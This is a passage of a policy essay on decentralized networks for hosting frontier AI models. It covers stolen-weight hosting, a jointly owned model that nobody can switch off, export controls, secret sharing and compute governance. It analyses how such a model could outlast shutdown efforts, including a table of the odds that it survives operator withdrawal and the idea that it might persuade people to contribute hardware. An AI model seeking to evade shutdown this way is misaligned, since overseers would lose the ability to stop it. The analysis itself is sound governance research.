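All four safeguards make the network depend on one company. A power cut or a court order that stops the owner's machines would stop the service for every honest customer. This dependence is good for safety, but it defeats the purpose for anyone who chose a decentralized network so that no company could cut them off.

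### Running weights stolen from somewhere else

Someone who has stolen a frontier model needs a place to run it. Kimi K3.1 Pro, currently the best open-weight model, has 3 trillion parameters, according to *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026). A stolen model of that size would take up 1.5 TB at 4 bits per weight. Twenty 96 GB GPUs in one data centre could hold it, with some room for attention caches. At Private Chutes' price of $2.25 an hour per GPU, this would cost $45 an hour, or $1,080 a day.

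Anyone able to steal a model from a leading lab could almost certainly afford the machines to run it, and a state would have its own data centres. Conventional companies rent out similar machines, so a decentralized network doesn't give such a thief any new capability.

A decentralized network might somewhat help a thief hide stolen weights. A tenant on a rental market such as Akash can pay in cryptocurrency and doesn't have to disclose what it runs. But the host could copy the weights from the thief, just as it could from the original owner. Secure hardware would help with this, and it would also prevent the host from seeing that the model was stolen.

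A network could also help a thief keep a public service running. An ordinary host can close the thief's account after one complaint, but on a network the thief can move to another operator in another country. But the scale would be small at present. Even if all 334 of Akash's GPUs in early 2026 had been 96 GB cards, they could have run only 16 copies of a model this size.

Pooling home computers would mostly help amateurs. LLaMA spread without a network partly because people could run it on their own machines. Its largest version had 65 billion parameters, which take up about 33 GB at 4 bits each. Within two weeks of Meta's release, the programmer Georgi Gerganov had published llama.cpp, free software for running LLaMA. A 1.5 TB model, by contrast, would need 63 gaming GPUs with 24 GB each. Linked over the internet at 50 ms per hop, they would take more than three seconds to generate each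 token.

Hobbyists could therefore jointly run a leaked frontier model that none of them could run alone, but few would have a reason to. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro answers much faster than such a network would, and it costs $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*).

### A model that nobody can switch off

A model with no single owner is the case that depends most on decentralized networks. *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem* (Long, 2024) proposes that many people train a model together, each contributing computing power in exchange for part ownership. They would receive credentials for using the model, which they could sell to customers. If any participant could extract the weights, the credentials would be worthless.

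Long argues that payment is necessary because volunteers can't supply enough computing power. Folding@home, a volunteer science project, peaked at 1.2 exaFLOPS (a measure of calculations per second) in 2020, while the GPUs Meta planned to own by the end of 2024 could do about 350. Networks that pay participants can grow much larger. Bitcoin miners used about 17 gigawatts on average in 2022, roughly 70 times the 0.24 gigawatts that Meta's GPUs would draw.

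The Bitcoin comparison shows that money can attract an enormous amount of hardware, but not that the hardware could train a model. Mining machines can't do the arithmetic that training requires, and miners hardly need to communicate with each other, while the nodes training a split model exchange data constantly. Nearly two years after the paper, Pluralis's largest training run was for a 13-billion-parameter model, less than half a percent of the size of Kimi K3.1 Pro.

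If someone trained a frontier model this way, it would be difficult to stop. Long calls this the no-off problem and considers it the most significant long-term risk of the idea. A few people at a company can order its servers switched off, but a decentralized model keeps running as long as enough nodes stay online. Because participants earn money from it, they have a reason to stay, and others have a reason to replace those who leave. A model that could influence people might even persuade them to contribute more hardware.

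Long writes that everyone would have to withdraw within a short time, but this is too pessimistic, because the model stops as soon as one of its parts has no holders left. Take the illustrative network from earlier, with 20 parts and ten copies of each on 200 nodes. If each operator independently leaves with probability q, the chance that the model stops is

1 − (1 − q¹⁰)²⁰.

| Share of operators who leave | Chance that the model stops |
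|---|---|
| 50% | 2% |
| 70% | 44% |
| 80% | 90% |
| 90% | Nearly 100% |

Authorities could therefore shut down half the nodes and probably still not stop the network. They would also have to act before the remaining nodes copied the scarce parts of the model to newcomers, and an operator who had left could return later with a part still on disk. A ten-party MPC committee, by contrast, is unreliable because any member can stop it by leaving, though a network with many committees would stop only if each of them lost a member.

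Long suggests that, in an emergency, outsiders could ruin a dangerous training run by joining repeatedly and contributing bad calculations. This would be expensive, and it would fail if the network could check all the work with little computation. If it failed, Long says, the only option left might be to physically disrupt the communications infrastructure. Bad training contributions also wouldn't damage a model that had finished training. An attacker would have to spoil its answers instead, and networks such as Gonka already penalize operators for invalid ones.

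A decentralized network can be built so that it can be shut down. Pluralis ran the first and last parts of its model itself, so it could end its 40-day run at any time. An owner that places a proprietary model on a network can likewise run a necessary part of it itself. The model becomes impossible to shut off only if the designers give up every such control or enough operators find a way around it.

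### Whether shared ownership would spread power

Long thinks that decentralized training would reduce the overall risk from frontier models despite the no-off problem, mainly by making power less concentrated. If most schoolchildren learn from AI tutors built on a few companies' models, those companies will have much influence over what the children believe. Small countries that can't afford a frontier model would have to use foreign ones, under rules their citizens never chose. Under Long's proposal, these countries could contribute some computing power and get a share of ownership and a say in the design.

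Everyone would also know what data and methods were used to make the model, information that companies now keep secret. Because no participant would have the full weights, changing the model would need the consent of many participants. No one could remove its safety training on their own, as anyone can with an open-weight model.

These are real advantages, but shared ownership could still leave power with a few people. Ownership in proportion to computing power favours whoever has the most GPUs, and Long accepts that they would have more influence. Large companies could join with their own data centres, and a few wallets already hold most of the stake in Bittensor's subnets. Long also expects cooperation to end the race between AI companies, but networks could race each other too, since members would earn more if their network had the better model.

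The transparency would be incomplete too, because hiding the weights rules out some safety evaluations, such as checking the activations for unwanted patterns. Long and colleagues suggest that a varied group of participants monitor the model together and publish measurements of its behaviour. This could catch bad answers, but knowing what went into a model and watching its output does not replace examining the model itself.

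The disagreement is partly about who would use an off switch well. A company that earns billions from a model may be as reluctant to stop it as thousands of part-owners would be. But a government can order one company to stop, and fine it or arrest its managers if it refuses. Doing this to hundreds of anonymous operators in different countries would be much harder. If a model is dangerous enough to need stopping, that difference seems more important than who shares the profits.

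The argument about power also doesn't apply to ordinary hosting. If Anthropic or Google put a model on a decentralized network and kept a veto over its use, the operators would earn some money but have no say in the model. If the company gave up the veto, people would lose a way to stop the model without gaining any accountable control over it.

### How long a leak would matter

A leaked model gives its new users an advantage only until they can download something as good. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured how long open models take to catch up, using a combined benchmark score from the testing company Artificial Analysis. On December 3, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, a level Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model, was 177 days behind. Several major open models since 2024 were two to six months behind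 when they came out.

By this measure, if a network leaked a new frontier model on its release day, outsiders would have it roughly three months before an open equivalent became available. If the leak came two months after release, that lead would be about one month.

Benchmarks may make open-weight models look better than they are. In *The Epoch Brief*, a newsletter from the research group Epoch AI, Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe a test in which six models attempted 11 realistic tasks from Epoch's own work. The best closed models did well on clearly defined tasks such as coding, but open-weight models struggled even with those.

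The gap in cybersecurity seems to be longer. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was the best open model on Epoch's cybersecurity index in October, with a score of 160, while the closed leaders scored 171. Mantell and Stewart put it six to seven months behind, though they warn that some scores come from only a few tests. Earlier in 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute had found a gap of four to seven months for slightly older open models, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

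Open models can already do serious damage. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six Firefox releases from security fixes that the browser's developers had published but not yet shipped to users. Each attack cost about $1,000. In a safety evaluation described in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, GLM-5.3's predecessor, GLM-5.2, refused none of the risky hacking and biology tasks. A criminal who can manage with these models does not need a stolen one or a network that hosts it.

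Nobody can switch off open models either, since anyone may keep a copy. Long predicted in 2024 that companies would stop giving away models that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train, but Moonshot and Amazon were still doing so in late 2026. A jointly owned model would therefore add most to the no-off problem if it were clearly better than the open ones. It would probably have to be better, because customers wouldn't pay for a model no better than a free one.

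### Models their owners haven't released

The three-month figure compares open models with closed ones that the public can use. As Raschka notes, labs may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. If a lab finished a model two months before releasing it, a leak on the day it was finished would give outsiders a model about five months ahead of the best open one.

Owners also withhold some models because they are unusually dangerous, and in those cases the delay itself is valuable. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected companies so that they could strengthen their security before attackers had anything similar. Six months after Mythos Preview's April debut, the best open model was still five points below its score of 165 on Epoch's cybersecurity index. By that measure at least, Uren (2026) was somewhat premature in arguing in June, in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the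 Mythos Debate Moot*, that open models had made the question of withholding it irrelevant. A leak in April would have taken away the time companies had to prepare. Rivals could also have trained the leaked model further, which would have brought later open models closer to the frontier.

Owners would use a network mainly to serve paying customers, so they have little reason to put an unreleased model on one. Such a model's weights are more likely to leak through theft from the lab, and a network adds little to that risk.

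But a public product can have the same weights as a restricted one, as Fable 5 and Mythos 5 do. If Anthropic put Fable 5 on a decentralized network, a leak of its weights would also give outsiders Mythos 5. An owner choosing a model to host this way would have to consider what it could do without its filters, and how far ahead of open models it would then be.

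## What compute governance and export rules could reach

Compute governance means regulating AI through its chips and data centres. Whoever holds a model's weights still needs hardware to run it. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) bases the case for compute governance on four properties of computing power. Large clusters are easy to detect because they use so much electricity. Governments can restrict access to chips much more easily than access to data or trained models. Officials can measure computing power, and a few companies dominate key steps in making the chips.

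Regulators could also work through cloud companies. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) considers how these companies could verify customers' identities, classify what customers run and measure the computing power they use. This is practical because one company owns the machines, bills the customer and can switch everything off. On a decentralized network, those roles belong to different people, who may not know who the others are.

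### Thresholds written for training

Existing compute thresholds mostly count the operations used to train a model. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) lists the main ones. The EU's AI Act requires safety evaluations for general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, and California's SB 53 sets reporting duties for developers who use more than 10²⁶. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) found that the EU threshold imposes no duties on inference. An owner that moved its model onto a network should keep its duties because it trained the model, but the thresholds don't cover the node operators.

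Counting inference operations in the same way wouldn't help much. A model that uses all of its trillion weights does roughly 2 trillion operations per token. A 1,000-token answer therefore takes about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations, whether or not it is harmful, which is 50 billion times less than California's threshold.

Regulators could register hardware instead. The strictest proposal Rahman considers would require registration of any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s. Rahman simulated a developer who trains on many smaller clusters joined by 100 Mbit/s connections. In the simulation, reaching the EU's training threshold took 34 nodes costing $31 million, and reaching California's took $3.8 billion of hardware. These costs are rough because the simulator extrapolates from smaller training runs.

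Inference is even easier to distribute than training if every node has a whole copy of the model, because the nodes don't need to exchange anything. Splitting one copy across nodes is harder, because each token has to pass through the parts in sequence and any delay between nodes slows it. Rahman found that delay hardly affects distributed training, in which nodes can work alone for long periods.

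The table shows how many 80 GB H100s an operator would need just to hold its part of a trillion-parameter model.

| What the operator holds | Memory | H100s | Must register under a 16-H100 limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of 20 plaintext parts | 50 GB | 1 | No |
| The whole model at 4 bits per weight | 0.5 TB | 7 | No |
| Two 64-bit secret shares of every weight | 16 TB | 200 | Yes |

The register would omit operators who could steal the whole model without help and include those who hold only random-looking numbers. Rahman recommends thresholds for both memory and computing speed, which would suit inference better. But a threshold low enough to cover seven H100s would also cover many universities and ordinary businesses.

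### Customers, operators and sites

The most important new American rule is *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs the Commerce Department's export controls. It took effect on November 19. Exporters now need a licence to supply advanced chips if they know that a data centre will use them to provide a large amount of computing power to companies based in China or other arms-embargoed countries. The rule also requires data centres and chip exporters to check who owns their customers.

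The law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of chip speed. An H100 counts for about 15,800 units, so the threshold is about 760 H100s. BIS adds up the computing power of "linked data centers", meaning sites networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole.

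A network like Chutes seems to fit much of that description. It is less clear whether a rack in someone's house is a data centre, or which of a hundred operators would have to apply for the licence. Current networks might also be too small to reach the licensing threshold. If all 334 of Akash's GPUs in early 2026 had been H100s serving Chinese companies, they would still have been under half of it. Three parties with 200 H100s each, enough to hold a secret-shared trillion-parameter model, would also fall below it.

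Regulators would need to know who the operators are, as well as the customers. With a proprietary model, they could go through its owner, a known company that can refuse to send weights or keys to anyone who won't identify themselves. Nobody can withhold the weights of an open-weight model in this way.

Inspectors would have trouble finding small sites. Rahman notes that satellite images and power-grid monitoring can reveal a frontier-scale data centre, but seven H100s draw about 5 kilowatts, less than many home car chargers. An inspector who found a secret-sharing node would see the sizes of the model's matrices and a disk full of random numbers. The inspector could not read the weights or the customers' prompts without help from other operators, who might be in other countries.

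Internet traffic could reveal more. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) notes that nodes training the INTELLECT-1 model synchronized only once every 38 minutes, and that a developer could vary the interval to hide the pattern. Parties running secret-shared inference can't hide this way, because they exchange thousands of messages for every token. A node with a whole copy of the weights would be much harder to spot, since it receives questions and returns answers like any other web service.

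A government order to shut down a model works if the owner still runs a part of the model that the network needs. Otherwise, the government faces the no-off problem, in which no single party can shut the model down.

### Whether a secret share counts as an export

In January 2025, the United States introduced the AI Diffusion Rule, which created an export control specifically for closed model weights. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* explains that the rule required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained on more than 10²⁶ operations. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher export controls, new license exceptions aim to protect AI*, it exempted open weights and any closed model less powerful than the best open ones. Open models now catch up with closed ones on benchmarks in about three months, so many closed models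 would have become exempt soon after release.

BIS never enforced the rule. It announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule and formally did so in November 2026, removing ECCN 4E091, the export category for model weights. An owner who sends weights abroad could still violate other rules, such as sanctions.

If a government restored the control, much would depend on how the law treats encrypted data. Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.18 Activities that are not exports, reexports, or transfers*, in the version last updated in January 2025, exempts sending or storing technology or software on four conditions:

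- It is unclassified.
- End-to-end encryption protects it between the sender and the intended recipient, and no third party receives the means of decryption.
- The encryption meets a federal standard or is at least as effective.
- Nobody intentionally stores it in an arms-embargoed country.

Suppose an American owner splits the weight 7 into 60 and 48, which add up to 7 modulo 101. The 48 is in effect the encrypted weight, and the 60 is the key. If the owner keeps the 60 and sends the 48 to a node in France, no third party has the key, so the exemption seems to apply. If the owner also sends the 60 to a node in Japan, a third party has the means of decryption, so the exemption seems not to apply. The owner could argue that the Japanese operator has only a random number and nothing to decrypt with it.

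It is unclear whether the exemption in section 734.18 covers running the model with MPC. The exemption covers sending, taking and storing data, and is written on the assumption that an intended recipient will eventually decrypt it. In MPC, the nodes compute with the data and nobody decrypts the weights. The section doesn't mention secret sharing or computing on encrypted data.

If the control returned, the exemption might apply as follows:

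| What the owner sends abroad | Does section 734.18 exempt it? |
|---|---|
| An encrypted file, with the key kept at home | Yes, if it meets all four conditions |
| Some secret shares, with the owner keeping one that is always needed | Probably for storage; unclear for running the model |
| All the secret shares, to separate operators | No clear answer |
| An encrypted file, with the key released to secure hardware | Unclear, because the operator might count as a third party with the means of decryption |
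| One plaintext part | No, though it is unclear whether a part would count as controlled weights |

Keeping every node in the United States wouldn't necessarily solve the problem. Section 734.18 exempts domestic transfers between people who aren't "foreign persons", and an owner can't establish that an anonymous operator isn't one.

According to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, BIS has historically held that letting foreigners use software on an American server isn't an export if they can't download the software or receive its code. A model's owner could therefore keep its nodes in the United States and sell the model's outputs to foreign customers, subject to the new rule on computing power and to sanctions.

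China's draft controls, published on October 16, 2026, make a similar distinction. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that they cover the overseas deployment of models with restricted technology, but not access through websites, apps or programming interfaces. Technology already public through open-source releases is also exempt. DIGITIMES's *China's proposed AI export controls target top-ranked foundation models, advanced agents* (2026) lists the highest-ranked models as a target. Deccan Chronicle's *China Eyes Curbs On AI, Biotech, Solar Exports* (2026) reports that the controls would ban outright the export of models trained on Chinese "core data".

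A Chinese company that placed secret shares of a restricted model on foreign nodes would arguably be deploying it overseas, even if no foreigner could read the weights. Because the draft focuses on deployment, it might cover secret sharing more easily than American rules about transfers do. The consultation closed on November 15, and exporters must register certain transfers until the final rules arrive. It is still unclear how China would treat a share.

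### Running a model only by joint consent

Secret sharing could also restrict the use of a model more tightly than its owner can today. If three governments each held one share and the protocol required all three, any one of them could stop the model from running by refusing to take part.

Participants in Long's proposed networks would also depend on one another's consent, but they would earn money by keeping the model running. Governments might join mainly to stop each other from using the model alone.

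Secret sharing might be attractive because other controls depend on the host's cooperation. Ansari rated twenty ways to monitor, verify or restrict inference and found none adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself. With secret shares, a state could tamper with its own machines as much as it liked and still be unable to use the model without the other shares.

This works only if nobody has kept a complete copy. Whoever trained the model had all the weights at some point and can't prove they deleted them. Training on secret shares from the start would avoid this problem, but MPC is already too slow to run a frontier model, and training takes far more computation.

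The governments would also have to choose between a strong veto and a reliable service. If running the model requires all three, any one of them can stop it permanently by leaving, or threaten to leave to win concessions on other issues. If it requires only two, any two can overrule the third or take the weights.

Consent also means little if the governments can't read the prompts they are approving. Prompts arrive split into shares, so the parties would have to reveal each prompt to one another before approving it. That might suit a jointly agreed scientific project, but not a government's secret work. A single answer could take days because the parties would be in different countries.

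A faster version would split only the decryption key among the governments. They would approve each launch of the model, which would then run at full speed in secure hardware at one site. But the host country would physically control the machines, and a major state is among the attackers best able to break into them.

According to AsiaOne, the United States and China set up a dialogue and a channel for reporting advanced-AI incidents only in September 2026. Running a model together would take much closer cooperation, so a few allied governments, or universities that had jointly paid for a model, would be more plausible first users.

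### Registration, front ends and location checks

A government could allow owners to host frontier models only with registered operators. Each owner would keep a list of its operators, which officials could audit. This rule would exclude the anonymous operators that permissionless networks are meant to admit, and it wouldn't affect people running stolen or open models.

A broader register of everyone with enough GPUs faces a stronger objection. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites Mueller's argument that AI computing is just distributed computing, so governing it would require total control of distributed computing infrastructure, which is unrealistic at best. This is a good reason not to rely on a universal register, but it applies much less to a register for one proprietary model, because the owner can withhold the weights from anyone who isn't on it.

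Regulators could also put duties on a network's front end, the service customers use to send queries. Many front ends belong to known organizations, which could check identities, keep records and block banned customers. In June 2026, two members of the US Congress, Josh Gottheimer and John Moolenaar, introduced a Cloud Security Act that would let cloud providers voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department, according to *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026). Networks that advertise that they can't read prompts probably wouldn't file many reports under a voluntary scheme.

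Mandatory checks would also have drawbacks. Ansari notes that identity checks for training involve a few large customers with long jobs, while inference involves huge numbers of small, often automated requests. Monitoring those requests also intrudes much more on people's privacy. And on a network like Petals, where the customer's own software finds the servers, there may be no front end to regulate unless the model's owner requires its signature on every prompt.

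Chip-based location checks are closer to becoming law. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) describes the Chip Security Act, which would require a way of locating exported AI chips through inspections, company statements or signals from the chips. Congress is considering adding it to the annual defence bill. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reports that on December 3 Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, backed a group of chip bills that committee members want in the defence bill.

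Signal-based checks can use the speed of light to limit how far a chip could be from a trusted server. The server sends the chip a message and times the reply. If the reply takes 10 milliseconds, the chip can be at most about 1,000 km away, because light in optical fibre can't travel farther and back in that time. A smuggler can delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away, but not closer.

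The Semiconductor Industry Association called such requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March. Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the bill, says that Nvidia, a member of the association, told him privately that it could meet them. Nvidia hasn't confirmed this.

*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) objects that the March text allows "periodic" inspections instead of signals. If operators can predict an inspection, they can move the evidence beforehand. Rehman has no legal training, but the wording quoted from the bill does permit predictable inspections. The bill also covers only chips sent to or transferred within foreign countries, so it would not cover a node that never left the United States.

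A location check would help a model owner confirm that a node is in an approved country. It could also support a data centre's claim to control a particular machine, but the distance estimate is far too coarse to identify a building. An operator could pass every location check and still open the machine to read its memory.
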